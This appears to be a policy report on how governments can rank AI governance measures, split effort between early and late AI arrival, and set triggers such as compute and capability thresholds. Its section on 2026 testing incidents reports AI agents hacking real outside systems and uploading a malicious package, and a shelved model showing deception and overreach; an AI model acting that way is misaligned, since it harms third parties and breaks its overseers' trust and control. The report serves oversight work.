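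Responding to a harm after it appears fails when the harm spreads faster than people can act. Suppose malicious software run by an AI agent doubles the number of machines it controls every 30 minutes, starting from one. A team that needs six hours to contain it will face 4,096 infected machines, while a team that needs two hours will face 16. But if the number doubles every five minutes, even the faster team will face nearly 17 million. At that speed, only defences that work automatically or were in place beforehand will help.

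It also fails when a harm is too large to absorb. A country with three spare high-voltage transformers can recover from the loss of three, but if attackers destroy thirty at once, replacing them could take more than a year. Some harms, such as a permanent authoritarian government or a disaster that kills much of the population, leave no chance to recover and adapt.

For harms like these, a government needs prevention as well. Microsoft calls for more societal resilience, better plans for when safeguards fail, and legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous capabilities. It also wants an evidence-based debate about whether some of those capabilities should be off-limits altogether. In the worked example, backup power and spare equipment would make a brief outage tolerable but would do much less about a national outage lasting weeks, which accounted for more than half the expected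 harm. Resilience can therefore reduce the need for legal authority to halt deployment, but it can't replace that authority.

### What experts judge effective

A government choosing among measures has little direct evidence of what works, so it must rely partly on expert opinion. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that developers of general-purpose models could take. The experts said whether each measure would effectively reduce each of four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The table shows the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four risks for the eight measures that did best overall.

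| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
| --- | --- |
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70% to 91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70% to 86% |
| Independent audit of models before release | 62% to 87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% to 75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63% to 83% |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 59% to 79% |
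| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51% to 84% |
| Risk thresholds, set by a third party, that halt development or release | 51% to 78% |

The results support starting with incident reporting and evaluation, but they do not give a ranking that a government could adopt as it stands. A measure that every expert expects to help a little would score 100%, while one that half of them expect to prevent a catastrophe would score 50%. The scores also leave out cost. Technical feasibility does not help rank the measures either, since at least 91% of the experts considered each one feasible.

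Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. Governance gaps often exist because one of these conditions is missing, so the scores estimate what a measure might achieve once the gap is closed. About 80% of the experts worked in universities or non-profit organisations and only 8% in industry, so the group may have underrated practical difficulties. The survey also predates the loss-of-control incidents of 2026, which might have changed some answers.

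Among the gaps in the worked example, incident reporting scored higher than thresholds that halt a model, which were the closest match to a power to halt deployment. The list did not include an international agreement, because all 27 measures were actions for developers. A measure may score low in a survey like this, or be missing from it, only because of whom the questions were about.

Governments that want more options can use the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, a database of 2,206 measures from 47 frameworks. The team screened more than 12,000 records and asked 104 experts to suggest further documents. Users can filter the measures by who should act, the stage of an AI system's life, and the risk addressed. A ministry could look up what a regulator can do about security weaknesses and check whether it has overlooked a cheaper remedy.

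The database records proposed measures, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that it doesn't show which of them organisations use or how well they work. A measure may appear in thirty frameworks because later authors copied earlier ones. The database also excludes documents about a single sector, so a health ministry would need to look elsewhere for measures specific to medicine.

### Why early arrival deserves extra effort

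After funding the measures that help whenever AI's effects arrive, a government must decide how much to spend on those that help only if arrival is early or only if it is late. In his essay for Forethought, Ord recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world would be least prepared.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put this argument into a model. He compared work on AI safety that assumes human-level AI within 20 years with work that assumes it 20 to 70 years away. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort spent on it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra researcher is worth ten times as much on a problem that will get a tenth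 of the effort. Late arrival leaves more time for other people to work on the problem, which makes extra work on it today less valuable. In symbols,

value of early work / value of late work = (*p*ₛ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₛ)

where s stands for soon and l for later. Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work is likely to prove, and *r* is the total effort the problem will receive before the solution is needed. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so early work was about three times as valuable although early arrival was much less likely.

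That model assumes that work today doesn't attract more work later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed instead that effort on each problem grows exponentially, so enlarging a field by 1% today leaves it 1% larger ever after. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was three times as much on the later one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes late work about one and a half times as valuable as early work.

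He expected the answer to lie between the two and tentatively concluded that early scenarios deserved more attention. The inputs were guesses by a handful of colleagues, whose estimates of the effort ratio alone ranged from 1.4 to 30. That range would move the first answer from about 0.5 to 10. The probabilities are also out of date, since many forecasters now expect powerful AI well before 2035. The structure is still useful because it shows that the best split of effort depends on what other people will do later as well as on the arrival date.

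### A rule for splitting a budget

The same logarithmic assumption leads to a simple rule. Suppose a government has *B* units of effort to divide now and puts the chance of early arrival at *p*. If arrival is late, future governments will have added *F* units of their own by then. Spending *E* units on early arrival leaves *B* − *E* for late arrival, and the last unit is worth *p*/*E* in the first use and (1 − *p*)/(*B* − *E* + *F*) in the second. The best split makes these equal, which gives

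*E* = *p*(*B* + *F*)

up to a maximum of *B*. With no future effort, the government should simply follow the odds. If *B* and *F* are both 100, an official who puts early arrival at 20% should devote 40 units to it, twice what the odds suggest.

Slow work can compound, which favours putting more effort into late arrival now. If each unit spent now on preparing for late arrival grows into *g* units by the time it is needed, for example because people trained today go on to train others, the rule becomes *E* = *p*(*B* + *F*/*g*). If other organisations already spend *e* units on early arrival, the government should reduce its own early-arrival effort by (1 − *p*)*e*. The table applies the rule to 100 units of effort and the two officials from the discussion of lead times. The other numbers are invented.

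| Assumption | Units for early arrival, broad view (20%) | Early view (46%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effort added later | 20 | 46 |
| Future governments add 100 units | 40 | 92 |
| They add 100, and slow work started now grows fivefold | 24 | 55 |
| They add 100, and others already spend 20 on early arrival | 24 | 81 |

Compounding removes most of the hedge on both views, so a government should ask which slow projects it would give up before it hedges heavily. The rule assumes that success is equally valuable at either date and that the effect will eventually arrive. If the official with the broad view thinks there is a 30% chance that the effect will never arrive, early arrival makes up 20/70, or 29%, of the cases in which it does, and the 40 units become 57.

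### Slow work and the danger of hedging too much

Ord thinks people who work on AI risk underrate projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. His example is a book that would take about five years to have an effect. On his own forecast, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, compared with 54% on the early view in the worked example. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that about half the time it will still be best after they allow for AI's arrival date.

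Such projects can grow enormously. When Ord met the political scientist Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Giving What We Can, a charity pledge organisation that Ord co-founded in 2009, has more than 10,000 members. But Ord picked these successes with hindsight, and most new fields and organisations never grow like this. A government that assumed fivefold growth for every training programme would spend too little on preparing for early arrival.

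In an earlier article on the timing of work to reduce existential risk, Ord argued that choosing the right direction, improving one's own abilities and helping the field to grow are most valuable when done early. More direct work is often better left until the problem is close and clearly visible. For a regulator, this suggests training inspectors now but postponing detailed rules for AI systems that don't yet exist.

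Plans for late arrival also need to account for how the world may change in the meantime. Ord notes in the Forethought essay that by 2035 other companies may lead the industry, China may have overtaken the West in chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. An agreement built around the few companies that lead today could be useless by then. It would probably last longer if it based duties on what a model can do.

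Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more against early arrival. He thinks specialists in AI risk already hedge strongly against it and may have begun betting on it, though he isn't sure because nobody can see all their work. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt worried about the opposite bias, that early scenarios would get too little attention because few people want to spend twenty years on a danger that will probably look imaginary afterwards. Both could be right, since much of the specialist field has developed since then. A ministry that relies on specialists for advice should ask what they would recommend if AI arrived in fifteen years.

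Short timelines justify backing riskier projects only if early arrival is likely enough. Some people favour such projects because a careful approach may not finish in time, leaving a risky one as the only real chance of success. Suppose a careful plan to establish a power to halt deployment has a 5% chance of working if arrival is early and a 90% chance if it is late. A rushed emergency law has a 20% chance if arrival is early but only 40% if it is late, because courts or a later government may undo it. Although the rushed law is four times as likely to work if arrival is early, it is the better choice overall only if the chance of early arrival exceeds 77%. Even the official with the early view puts the chance below that, and so should choose the careful plan.

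The argument is stronger for a few projects within a large portfolio, since a funder can lose a small stake without much harm. It is weaker for projects whose failure would damage the rest. For example, a botched law could make legislators unwilling to try again.

### Whether distant risks crowd out present harms

Critics of hedging say that attention to future catastrophes comes at the expense of people whom AI is already harming. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that treating AI risk as a technical problem favours technical fixes over rights, accountability and remedies for victims, and so affects which harms get priority.

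Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, drew attention to its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but not less concerned about present harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate risks than existential ones.

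This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It is much weaker evidence about budgets, because people can become more afraid of rogue AI without caring less about biased hiring software, while a regulator has a fixed number of working hours to divide between them. The participants also weren't allocating money, and reading a few headlines is different from years of lobbying and news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question.

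Researchers could study that question more directly by tracking budgets, staff and parliamentary time before and after a government takes up catastrophic risk. Work on present harms may lose nothing if the new work brings new funding, but it probably will lose resources if the same staff have to do both. Some measures avoid the conflict. For example, a reporting system can cover both a faulty scan reader and an AI agent that escapes from a test.

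Until there is better evidence, a government can protect work on present harms by reserving staff for it before dividing the rest between early and late arrival. Suppose a ministry has 100 people working on AI and reserves 20 for harms that are already occurring. If future governments will add 80 people's worth of effort, the official with the broad view would assign 0.2 × (80 + 80) = 32 of the remaining 80 to early arrival and 48 to late arrival. The size of the reserve is a political choice, but publishing it would let people see whether work on distant risks was taking staff from it.

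## Setting triggers and revising the ranking

A government that prepares now and postpones stricter rules must still decide what would make it adopt them. If it puts off that decision too, it will probably make it during a crisis. Officials can decide beforehand by setting triggers, which pair an observable event or threshold with the action that will follow.

### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for planners who face deep uncertainty, such as water managers who don't know how fast the sea will rise. Planners choose a first action and work out the conditions under which it would no longer meet its objective. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's "sell-by date". It varies between scenarios and only has to be roughly right, for example "in 40 to 60 years". Planners then agree on the actions that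 could come next, choose signals to watch, and hold each later action back until its signals reach values fixed in advance.

Their example is the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies large parts of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They estimated that the current plan would be good enough for about 30 years and that modest improvements would add about ten. Some choices rule out others. If the Dutch keep the lake at its present level and rely on large pumps to prevent floods, they can't also raise the lake to store water for droughts. Drawing the pathways reveals this conflict before anyone builds the pumps. A British law that divided all AI powers among sector regulators might similarly make it harder to later create a single power to halt a model.

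There is little evidence that the method produces better decisions. Haasnoot and colleagues simplified the Dutch case heavily and call it a first tentative test. The method is also easier to apply to water than to AI, because the sea rises slowly and anyone can measure it. According to ClimateChangePost, the Dutch took about half a century to finish the defences they began after a disastrous flood, but a trigger for AI may leave only months to act.

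### A pathway for the power to halt deployment

In the worked example, Britain prepares by passing a law that creates a power to halt deployment, which Parliament must activate before anyone can use it. Suppose the signal for activating it is the length of the longest cyberattack that a model can complete unaided in half its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Officials judge that a model becomes dangerous at 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

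If this length doubles every *T* months, the time left once it reaches a threshold θ is

time left = *T* × log₂(*D*/θ)

where *D* is the dangerous level. The trigger is useful only if the time left exceeds the lead time of the response plus any delay in noticing that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose activation takes six months, testers measure the signal every three months, and they need another month to analyse the results. The government then needs ten months. If the length doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace for software tasks, ten months is 2.5 doublings. The threshold can therefore be no higher than 1,000/2^2.5, or about 177 hours.

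| Part of the pathway | Entry (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| First action | Pass the dormant power, hire testers and secure access to models |
| Signal | Longest attack a model completes unaided in half its attempts |
| Who measures it | The AI Security Institute, every three months, including unreleased models |
| Threshold | 175 hours |
| Authority to act | The minister must ask Parliament to activate the power within two weeks |
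| Time needed | Up to 4 months to notice and 6 to respond |
| Time left after the trigger | 10 months |
| Next action | An international agreement |

The margin is so small that the trigger would come too late if the length doubled every three months, because only seven and a half months would be left. Progress can also jump, and allowing for another jump like the one that surprised Cotra, from 5 hours to 12, would lower the threshold to about 73 hours. A lower threshold makes a false alarm more likely, but a false alarm does little harm here because activating the power doesn't halt anything. Officials could stop a particular model only after it failed a safety test.

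By the same formula, an unprepared government that would take three years to create the power and four months to notice the signal needs 40 months of lead time, or ten doublings. It would have to set the threshold at about one hour, which models passed long ago on software tasks. Such a government is already late and shouldn't wait for a trigger.

The power to halt is also useful for only a limited time, because it does little once anyone can download an equally dangerous open-weight model. Suppose such a model is released a year after the first closed model reaches 1,000 hours. If the government waited for its 175-hour trigger before starting talks on an international agreement, it would have 22 months for a task that takes five years. It should start the talks now and use triggers only for steps that take months.

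### Choosing a signal

| Signal | Time it usually leaves | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute (the computing power used to train a model) | Longest, because developers plan it before training | The same compute produces a more capable model each year |
| Measured capability | Weeks or months before release, if testers get early access | Tests can miss abilities, and companies control access |
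| Incidents | Little, because the ability already exists | Somebody has to notice and report them |
| Adoption | Often years, for effects that need many users | Says almost nothing about harm that one user can cause |

Adoption would be a good trigger for helping displaced workers but a poor one for the power to halt, because a single criminal group is enough to carry out an attack. Measured capability tracks the danger most closely, but it can change suddenly. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which solved over 25% of the problems in a mathematics test on which earlier models had managed 2%. A threshold of 10% on that test would have given no warning.

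Companies may also change how they describe their work to stay below a threshold. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, address this problem in a proposal to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Their criteria for a definition are also useful for triggers. The definition should still work when companies relabel their activities, reasonable experts should apply it in the same way, and it should count some harmless work rather than miss work that speeds up AI.

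Using two signals can make a timely warning more likely or a false alarm less likely. Suppose each signal has a 70% chance of giving a warning in time and a 10% chance of a false alarm, and the two are independent. If either signal is enough to trigger a response, the chance of a timely warning rises to 91% and the chance of a false alarm to 19%. If the government requires both, the chances fall to 49% and 1%. Either signal should be enough to trigger a cheap response, such as extra testing, while an expensive one might require both.

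### Compute thresholds after Anthropic's disclosure

Legislators like training compute because a developer knows it before the model exists. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California's 2025 law on the most advanced models uses the same figure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

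In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). These included models that advanced the frontier, and many used far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). A threshold of 10^26 applied to each model separately would therefore have missed most of a leading company's releases that year. The EU's lower threshold may have caught them.

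Few people seem to have expected this. In early 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that its Sonnet 3.7 model was below 10^26 but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). A legislator who read this could reasonably have assumed that the threshold would soon cover most new models.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. If they did, the threshold still covers the models that matter most today, but it may not cover equally capable ones in a year or two.

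A fixed compute threshold gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep covering the same ability, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Each cut would bring in more small developers. Compute is therefore better for deciding which models to test than for deciding which are dangerous. A rule could also cover every new model from a company that has crossed the threshold once.

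In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. Loss is a result of training, so a company can't get around a limit on it by training more efficiently. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could become much better at cyberattacks in that stage while its pretraining loss stayed the same. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but says a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

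### The 2026 testing incidents

In the summer of 2026, models from several companies got into real outside systems during security tests. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed four more cases between 30 July and 9 September. Anthropic's September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

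Official priorities soon changed. In October the White House task force demanded immediate disclosure. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that such incidents had damaged trust in AI. Because the MPs didn't rank their ten gaps, nobody can tell whether the incidents made mandatory reporting or the power to halt more urgent to them.

How far such news should move a ranking depends partly on how much more likely the incidents are if dangerous agents arrive early. Suppose they are twice as likely. The official with the broad view puts the chance of early arrival at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The news doubles those odds to 2 to 4, a 33% chance. In the regret table, acting becomes better than preparing once the chance passes about 43%, so the official should keep preparing. The official would have reason to switch only if the incidents were more than three times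 as likely under early arrival.

The official could overreact by counting the same evidence several times. Doubling the odds once for each of Anthropic's four cases would raise the chance of early arrival from 20% to 80%. But the four cases shared a cause, so once the official has allowed for the first, the others add little evidence about arrival dates. The same applies to four news stories about one incident. Anthropic's cases are much better evidence that companies should have to report failures during testing, because those failures have already happened.

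### If-then commitments and the shelved OpenAI model

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated level of ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies built around such promises. The policies cover the level at which an ability would pose a severe risk, the security of model weights, safeguards against misuse, and the conditions for halting deployment or development if the ability arrives before the safeguards. Pachocki's proposal has the same form, since companies would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

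OpenAI used its own framework in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* justified stronger safeguards by citing the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

A clearer case followed on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that, according to Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, the model had shown high levels of deception in tests and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. Deception and overreach are most dangerous in a model like that. OpenAI gave up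 a valuable product because of them, which is good evidence that a company's internal trigger can work.

This case is weaker evidence that such triggers will work when the stakes are higher. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders can't tell from that where the bar was or whether the company had set it before seeing the results. The commercial cost was also limited. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) described the decision as a delay, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A company with no other new model to sell and a rival pulling ahead would face a harder choice.

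In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not make the decision. OpenAI's own policy proposals would leave it with companies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed federal framework cannot block deployment, while a rival framework would let officials block or reverse deployments that fail. If OpenAI had decided to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the evaluator in its proposal could not have stopped it.

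### Automatic rules, discretion and expiry dates

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes a framework for ministries, courts and regulators through 2030. It has six layers:

- monitoring what AI can do
- classifying each use by risk and by how easily people can reverse an error
- if-then controls that take effect automatically
- several overlapping safeguards
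- redesigning work and responsibilities around AI
- reviews every three or six months

Xavier wants the framework to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. He says he hasn't tested it, and he leaves institutions to choose their own thresholds, so the framework is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that automatic triggers work.

Kolt and colleagues draw three requirements from complexity theory, the study of systems whose many interacting parts make them hard to predict. Governments should be able to act early and on a large scale, their rules should adapt to new information, and their risk thresholds should allow action on incomplete evidence. For instance, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after worrying interim test results, without waiting for final results.

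The argument for acting on incomplete evidence is that harm can multiply as it spreads through connected systems, while the cost of an early precaution usually grows at a steady rate. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit a month, and the harm it prevents starts at 0.1 units and doubles every month. After six months, the precaution has cost 6 units and the harm has reached 6.4. After twelve months, the precaution has cost 12 units and the harm has reached about 410. The argument is strong for self-spreading malicious software but much weaker for a faulty scan reader, whose harm grows only as more hospitals install it.

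Kolt and colleagues also found that NIST's framework, the EU's AI Act and other prominent examples can all be changed, but don't specify what information would prompt a change. They see some advantage in this, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything. Xavier's automatic controls, by contrast, have the advantage that officials can't ignore them. A government can combine the two advantages if the trigger determines when officials must decide and publish their reasons, but officials choose the response. Automatic action makes sense where harm would spread faster than officials could meet.

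Adaptable rules can also disappear, as Biden's order did when President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under a sunset clause, a law lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This suits a restriction based on weak evidence, since somebody has to make the case for keeping it. It suits a dormant power or a team of testers less well, because the protection could lapse shortly before it is needed. On the broad view, there is an 8% chance that dangerous agents arrive between years five and seven, just after a five-year clause would have expired. Laws establishing these protections should require a review but stay in force unless the legislature repeals them.

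How often to hold reviews depends on how fast the signal changes. If an ability doubles every four months, it grows by about 70% between quarterly reviews but eightfold between annual ones. An annual review is enough for adoption by firms, which changes much more slowly.

### How triggers and reviews fail

People are most tempted to loosen a threshold when a model is about to cross it. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company had such a clause, one careless competitor could lead them all to loosen their requirements. Some reasons for raising a threshold are sound, such as proof that a test overstates what a model can do. A government could allow changes for these reasons but require approval from a body that the threshold doesn't bind,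 and apply the new threshold only to models tested after the change.

A trigger is also unreliable if only the company can see the signal. 机器之心 describes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, that appear on charts Anthropic published in December. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best released model. A government that tested only released models would have been months behind.

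Outside evaluation helps, but companies can still limit what the public learns. Under the terms of its study of Anthropic, METR had to accept redactions but could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. That is a reasonable minimum, because it lets outsiders know how much they are taking on trust. Anthropic began publishing how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees AI agents, and how it divides its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff. All of this is voluntary, so a pathway that depends on a company's figures should state what happens if the company stops publishing them, for example by treating a missing figure as one that has crossed the threshold.

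Reviews can also add items to a list without removing any. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Governance gaps can stay on a list in the same way, because officials will get the blame if they remove an item and the harm occurs, but lose nothing by keeping it. After a few years the list may contain forty unranked priorities.

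A limit on the number of items on the list would force reviewers to compare them. An item should come off the list when somebody has used the new power successfully, when the risk falls within the government's tolerance, or when another measure covers it. For instance, if Britain passes a reporting duty, incident reporting should stay on the list until companies are sending useful reports and officials are reading them. The record can name a trigger that would bring it back, such as a serious incident that nobody reported.

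### A record of each revision

A short public record lets an outsider judge whether a government revised its ranking for good reasons. The example uses the broad view and the invented figures for the cost of a two-year delay.

| Question | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| What moved? | The power to halt fell from first to second, behind incident reporting |
| Which estimate changed? | Its lead time, from three years to five |
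| What is the evidence, and who supplied it? | The government's legislative timetable, published in March 2027, has no room for the bill until 2029 |
| Did an earlier record name this as a reason to revise? | Yes. It said that a lead time of four years or more would reopen the ranking |
| What did the change do to the numbers? | The cost of delay fell from 1.5 to 1.2 per unit of effort. Incident reporting stayed at 1.4 |
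| Who decided, and who disagreed? | The minister decided. The AI Security Institute objected |
| What would reverse the decision? | A shorter bill that could work within three years |

An outsider can check that the evidence is older than the decision, that it bears on the estimate that changed, and that the new order follows from the new numbers. This entry passes all three checks, but the power to halt moved down the list because the government was slow to find time for it. Ministers could therefore push any unwelcome measure down the list by delaying it. The institute might point this out in its objection, which is a good reason to publish dissent.

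Several years of records are more informative than a single entry. Honest revisions should sometimes make a gap more urgent and sometimes less. If every revision gives the government more time or raises a threshold just before a model reaches it, outsiders have good reason to suspect that the government chose the result before weighing the evidence.
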